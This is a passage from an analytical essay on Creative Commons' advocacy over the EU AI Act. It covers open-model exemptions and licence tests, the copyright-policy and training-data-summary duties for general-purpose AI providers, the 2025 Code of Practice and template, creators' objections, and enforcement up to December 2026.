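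The same reasoning explains why models with systemic risk get no exemption. The Act excuses open models from documentation because publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already makes them fairly transparent. But transparency does not remove systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. People can misuse a transparent model as well as a secret one. Openness can even make the harm harder to stop. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

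### Which licences count as open

After the December 2023 deal, CC noted in *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version Appears to Include Promising Changes* (2023) that people still disagreed about what counted as an "open source license" for AI. It hoped that only models whose openness provided transparency would benefit. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) settled much of the question. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind providers or the courts.

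A licence qualifies only if it lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the author and share adapted versions on the same terms, but it may not limit the model to research or non-commercial use, or require companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence.

A model under CC BY or CC BY-SA could qualify as open under this test, but one under CC's NonCommercial or NoDerivatives licences could not.

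The guidelines are less clear about restrictions meant to prevent harm. Under one paragraph, a licence should allow use without restrictions apart from credit and share-alike terms, but a later paragraph also allows safety terms that are proportionate, objective and aimed at significant risks. This matters for BLOOM, a language model that the July signatories cited as a success of open research. Its developers released it under a "Responsible AI License", which forbids a list of harmful uses, so whether the licence qualifies would depend on how the Commission judged each restriction.

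The provider must also not charge for the model. The European Commission counts it as charging if a provider offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there, or if it lets academics use the model free but makes businesses pay. Optional paid support is acceptable. This condition resembles the July paper's proposal that commercial use should bring stricter duties, but under the Act, an open model that loses the exemption because its provider charges for it has to meet the ordinary documentation duties, not those for systemic risk.

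Small research projects may also escape all of these rules because the Commission raised its proposed threshold for the computing power above which it will normally treat a model as general-purpose. Among its earlier examples, the models that fall below the new threshold came from academic groups and research non-profits, and the Commission considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This meets some of the concern behind the April letter, but the threshold is set in guidelines that the Commission can change.

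### Objections to the exemptions

Safety researchers who oppose releasing the weights of powerful models argue that a release can't be undone. Users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what they do or cut off their access. Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024) reports that some people raised such security concerns during the negotiations, while others argued that a law without exemptions would stifle innovation and knowledge sharing.

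CC and its co-signatories replied that openness also makes AI safer, because outsiders can examine it. Their best example is Lensa, an app that turned photographs into glamorous portraits and produced sexualised images of women. It used Stable Diffusion, an image model trained on a public dataset from LAION, so a reporter could search the dataset and find specific pictures that made such output more likely, which she could not have done with a closed system.

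The example is convincing about bias, which outsiders can find and developers can then correct. It does little to answer the worry about misuse by people who download the model. CC had already conceded that open-source AI makes harmful uses more accessible. The Act gives safety critics part of what they want. The developer of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce its risks before and after an open release, but may still release it. For models below that level, the Act's GPAI rules let developers publish weights without any risk assessment.

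Another criticism is that some of those asking had a commercial interest in the outcome. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. In July 2023 GitHub hosted nearly 1.8 million machine-learning projects and Hugging Face more than 250,000 models. A rule that uploading a model creates no duties would have protected their users and, indirectly, their businesses. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* openly describes the company's lobbying, which began in 2021 and included a speech in Brussels by its chief executive.

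This is a good reason to read the texts critically, but it does not make their arguments wrong. Four of the six July signatories were non-profits, and the paper says openly that it represents both commercial and non-profit interests. Its proposed two tiers would also have been a poor way to help Microsoft, because the stricter duties would have applied to companies that deploy models commercially.

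The hardest criticism to answer is that a model can qualify as open while its developer keeps the training data secret. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, but not the data. This falls short of the standard set by the July signatories, who said that people need meaningful transparency about training data, including where it came from and how the developer processed it, to study and modify an AI system as they would open-source software. The mandatory summary narrows the gap, but it doesn't let people search the data as the reporter did with Lensa. By contrast, *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, criticises the Act for taking too narrow a view of open source.

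### Did the joint texts change the law?

CC described the final treatment of open systems as "consistent with our advocacy", which is an accurate but modest claim. Many others wanted similar changes. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, the AI company Stability AI also complained that Parliament's text excluded models from the open-source exemption and took a "one size fits all" approach. In December 2023, Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo reported for Reuters that two European AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had criticised the proposed rules, and that France, Germany and Italy had pushed to let makers of generative AI regulate themselves.

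Unlike CC, the governments had a seat in the negotiations through the Council. The timing also makes their influence a plausible explanation. Parliament had the April letter before it voted and kept the exclusion anyway, and the law changed only in the trilogue. The legislators then exempted open models from technical documentation that CC and its allies had been willing to accept, so the July paper can't explain that part. The paper may have given negotiators useful arguments or wording, but showing that would require a negotiator's account or a draft that can be traced to the paper, and neither has turned up.

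## How did Creative Commons try to shape the duties of general-purpose AI providers?

Creative Commons (CC) first opposed any duties for the makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, then accepted them provided that the heaviest applied to the most important models. CC got most of what it wanted on training data. The AI Act requires GPAI providers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but not to list the works they used. Many creators' groups wanted far more detail.

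### From no duties to graduated ones

The European Commission's original proposal did not deal with general-purpose AI (GPAI) directly, and in October 2022 Creative Commons (CC) argued that this was the right approach. CC considered duties on the makers of general models "unnecessary" because the Act would already cover any company that used such a model to build a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants. It also argued that makers who wanted these companies as customers would have a commercial reason to help them comply. If legislators regulated GPAI anyway, CC asked for rules that were "tailored and proportionate", did not constrain open-source tools, and focused on cooperation between makers and the users they dealt with regularly.

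This argument works only if the screening company has enough bargaining power, which it may not. The model's maker knows what went into the training data, but a small customer can't easily force a large supplier to disclose it. The argument also doesn't address copyright. A developer copies works when it trains the model, before anyone builds a high-risk system, so duties on high-risk systems would do little for a writer whose work the developer used.

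CC published the post eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By July 2023 it had signed the joint paper on open source, which proposed two tiers of duties for foundation models. It later explained that it had proposed tiers "in light of" Parliament's plan to include these models. That suggests CC had fallen back on its second choice of 2022 without necessarily changing its mind about the first.

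### The October 2023 statement

Creative Commons (CC) and COMMUNIA issued their joint statement on 23 October 2023, the day before a key trilogue meeting on the Act. Spain, which was leading the talks for the Council, was considering a more tailored approach to foundation models, and the signatories welcomed its emphasis on transparency. CC listed four signatories: itself, COMMUNIA, CC's Italian chapter and Centrum Cyfrowe, a Polish non-profit. They described themselves as representing "knowledge users and creative communities", but the list is poor evidence of wide support because CC helped to found COMMUNIA.

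Creative Commons wanted developers to be open about all their training data, not only the copyrighted part. Article 53(1)(d) of the adopted Act takes this approach by requiring a summary of the content used for training, copyrighted or not. In one way this wider duty is easier to meet, because developers don't have to work out which of billions of web pages are still under copyright.

The signatories also asked for lighter transparency duties for small companies, non-commercial developers and open-source models. They warned that heavy duties would leave AI development to a few rich companies. The legislators granted only part of this request. Open-source developers still have to write the summary and the copyright policy. Small companies may write a shorter summary, but developers don't get this relief just for being non-commercial.

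The signatories welcomed a proposal that would have made developers disclose the copyright policies they followed. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs, but it doesn't require them to publish that policy.

The signatories were most troubled by the unclear duty to provide a detailed summary of training data. They said developers should not have to "literally list out every item", because such a list was impractical and unnecessary for respecting opt-outs or assessing compliance with the mining exception. They were right about respecting opt-outs, since a developer does that by checking for them when it collects the data. But to assess compliance from outside, a writer has to know whether the developer collected her work. Some lists are also more practical than others.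 Working out the copyright status of every web page would be an enormous task, but a crawler can easily record the address of each page it copies.

The legislators sided with CC. Recital 107, reproduced in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A provider can name its main datasets and describe its other sources. The Act also made the AI Office responsible for writing a template. The signatories had suggested something similar, but they had asked for an independent body, and the AI Office is part of the Commission.

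Creators' groups were asking the same negotiators for the opposite. Mangin, in *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*, reports that organisations of journalists, literary translators, scriptwriters and songwriters appealed on 23 November 2023 for strong record-keeping duties and for a requirement that anyone deploying an AI system prove its training had complied with the law.

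### CC's verdict on the deal

On 11 December 2023, days after negotiators reached agreement, Creative Commons called the result "promising" compared with Parliament's text. It welcomed the requirement for a summary of sources instead of a list of works. It suggested that a developer might, for example, only have to state that it had used web data from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. It was less sure about the requirement for a copyright policy, and couldn't see what this added to the existing duty to obey the law.

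CC also criticised the cutoff for the strictest duties as "an arbitrary technical threshold" with at best a limited relationship to a model's real-world impact. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). That figure doesn't depend on how many people use the model, so a smaller model with millions of users may fall below the threshold. But a developer can estimate the figure before release, when nobody yet knows how widely people will use the model.

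The adopted text partly addresses CC's criticism. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can classify a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including the number of users. It can also accept a provider's argument that a model above the threshold poses no such risk. The copyright duties apply to GPAI models both above and below the threshold.

CC also worried about models trained outside the EU. It understood why the legislators wanted to stop companies from training in a country with looser rules and then selling in Europe. But it feared that the most restrictive rules would become a global standard, and that a developer might face legal trouble merely for putting a model on a website accessible worldwide. The legislators kept the rule in Recital 106, which applies the copyright-policy duty wherever the training took place, so that no provider can compete in the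 EU by following lower copyright standards.

The duty requires a copyright policy for models on the EU market, but it does not make all training outside the EU an infringement of EU copyright. The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, links liability to copying "in the territory of the relevant Member State". The Commission could fine a US developer for having no policy, but a court would still have to decide whether any copying broke EU law. Even so, a developer that crawls the web once for a worldwide model may well follow the EU policy everywhere, as CC predicted.

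### The Code of Practice and the template

Article 53 sets out both duties in a few lines. More detail came in July 2025, with the GPAI Code of Practice on the 10th and the Commission's template for the summary on the 24th. Signing the code is voluntary, but every GPAI provider must meet both duties.

In December 2023 CC had promised to keep engaging on training-data transparency. No CC submission on the code or the template has turned up, and none of the AI policy briefs listed on its website is about either one. CC may still have taken part. More than 1,000 stakeholders gave input on the code, and CC could have commented without publishing anything or worked through COMMUNIA, as it had in 2016.

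COMMUNIA belonged, in its own name, to the working group on transparency and copyright and spoke at one of its meetings (COMMUNIA, 2025). In a September 2024 submission that CC did not sign, COMMUNIA asked for details that CC had not requested in 2023, including a weighted list of the top websites in scraped data, the names of licensors, and the date after which a developer no longer took account of new opt-outs. COMMUNIA also said that providers should not be able to withhold such basic information as a trade secret.

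A company that signs the code's copyright chapter commits to:

- write its copyright policy in a single document and put it into practice
- respect paywalls and similar barriers, and keep its crawlers off sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial-scale infringers
- obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs
- take technical measures to prevent its models from producing infringing copies of training material
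- name a contact point and deal with complaints from rightsholders.

For open models, signatories only have to warn users in the documentation against infringing uses. For other models, they must prohibit such uses in their terms, which a free and open-source licence could not do.

The code only encourages signatories to publish a summary of their policy. In *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice*, COMMUNIA called this a "missed opportunity" and said the drafters had abandoned all public disclosure commitments. The second claim is overstated, because signatories must still make public which crawlers they use and how they respect opt-outs. Every provider, whether or not it signed the code, is also asked to describe its opt-out measures in the template. The public can therefore see part of the policy, which is closer to what CC welcomed in 2023 than Article 53(1)(c)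 alone would suggest.

### What a provider must disclose about Common Crawl

In CC's example, how much a provider must disclose depends on who collected the data. If a provider downloads a snapshot of Common Crawl, the template treats it as a publicly available dataset. The provider must name it if it is "large", meaning it exceeds 3% of all the public datasets of the same type, such as text, used for training. Smaller datasets need only a general description. If the provider collects the same pages with its own crawler, it must disclose much more.

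| Information | Large Common Crawl snapshot | Provider's own crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Name of the dataset and a link | Names and purposes of the crawlers |
| Method | How the provider chose pages, if it used only some | How the crawlers behaved, for example at paywalls |
| Period of collection | Not required if there is a link | First and last month |
| Websites | No list | Top 10% of domains by amount of content |
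| Opt-outs | Measures taken by the provider or the dataset's supplier | Measures taken by the provider |

Creative Commons' interpretation in December 2023 was nearly right, since a provider can describe Common Crawl with little more than its name, a link and a few sentences. This is of limited use to a writer with her own website, who can look for her pages in the public archive but can't tell whether the provider kept them after filtering.

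The code has a similar gap, because its opt-out commitments cover only crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run for it. The drafters had proposed that signatories also check third-party datasets, but dropped the idea after what COMMUNIA describes as criticism from all categories of stakeholders. Copyright law still applies to such data, but a developer that downloads someone else's crawl commits to less and discloses less than one that crawls the web itself.

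CC had also hoped that the rules would distinguish a model's original developer from those who adapt it. The rules for the training-data summary do this, because a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to describe only the data it used for the modification.

### The creators' case

Creators' groups objected before and after the Commission finished its work. Creativity Works!, a coalition of film, publishing, music, broadcasting and sports bodies, attacked the drafts in a letter of 12 May, *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns* (2025). It thought developers could evade the template's size thresholds by splitting data into small parts. It argued that such thresholds would have let the use of Books3, a collection of pirated books, go undetected.

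A broader protest followed the final texts. Forty organisations, including unions of actors, musicians and journalists as well as record companies and publishers, signed IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) on 30 July. They said the Commission had "largely ignored" the people Article 53 was meant to protect, "to the sole benefit" of AI companies that infringe copyright. They rejected the claim that the template would give sufficient transparency about most works used in training, and asked the Commission to revisit the whole package.

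The changes to the drafts make it hard to accept their charge that the Commission largely ignored them. Creativity Works! had complained that the code required only "best efforts" on opt-outs other than robots.txt, and only "reasonable" measures against crawling pirate sites. The final commitments on both are firmer. The coalition described a 5% threshold for naming datasets, and the final figure is 3%, with a rule against splitting datasets, though the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. However, the coalition also found the draft code too weak on data from third parties, and the drafters then removed the proposed checks altogether.

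The Books3 example is also still relevant. If a developer trains on 10 terabytes of public text, including 100 gigabytes of pirated books, the developer may describe the books in general terms without naming the collection, because they make up 1% of the total.

CC opposed heavier duties on the grounds that only large companies could afford them. This is plausible, because a company with a legal department can absorb a fixed cost that would stop a small research group, but the October 2023 statement gave no figures. *A planned code of practice* (2025), from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, similarly criticised the copyright measures for applying to GPAI models of every size, and called the code's third draft unnecessarily restrictive. The final template slightly weakens CC's argument, because a small or medium-sized company has to list at most 1,000 of the domains it crawled itself.

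The creators' groups had little quantitative evidence either. Their July statement cites nearly 7% of EU economic output and nearly 17 million jobs, which shows the size of their industries but not how much AI training has cost them. Data on what a summary costs small and large developers, or on how many rightsholders have been able to act on one, would help settle the argument, but none has turned up.

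One possible compromise is already in the Commission's notice, which recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular website. This is voluntary for now, but if it were compulsory, the writer could find out about the provider's own crawling without the item-by-item list that CC opposed. In its 2026 reply to Parliament, the Commission said it would explore the need for further mechanisms to help rightsholders get information.

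### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained enforcement powers that cover copyright policies and training-data summaries, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the summary template correctly, but it will not investigate whether a model was trained on a particular work. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary.

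The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a complaints tool and a channel for whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission had picked developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores the request can expect a second request, followed by a fine.

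Euractiv also found that many developers had published only thin summaries or none. This supports the creators' complaint that they still can't see what developers used, but the cause may be noncompliance more than a weak template.

The Commission is still working out its procedures. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft rules would let certain investigative steps restart the five-year time limit for imposing fines, to a maximum of ten years. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. No fine over a copyright policy or a training-data summary had come to light by early December 2026.
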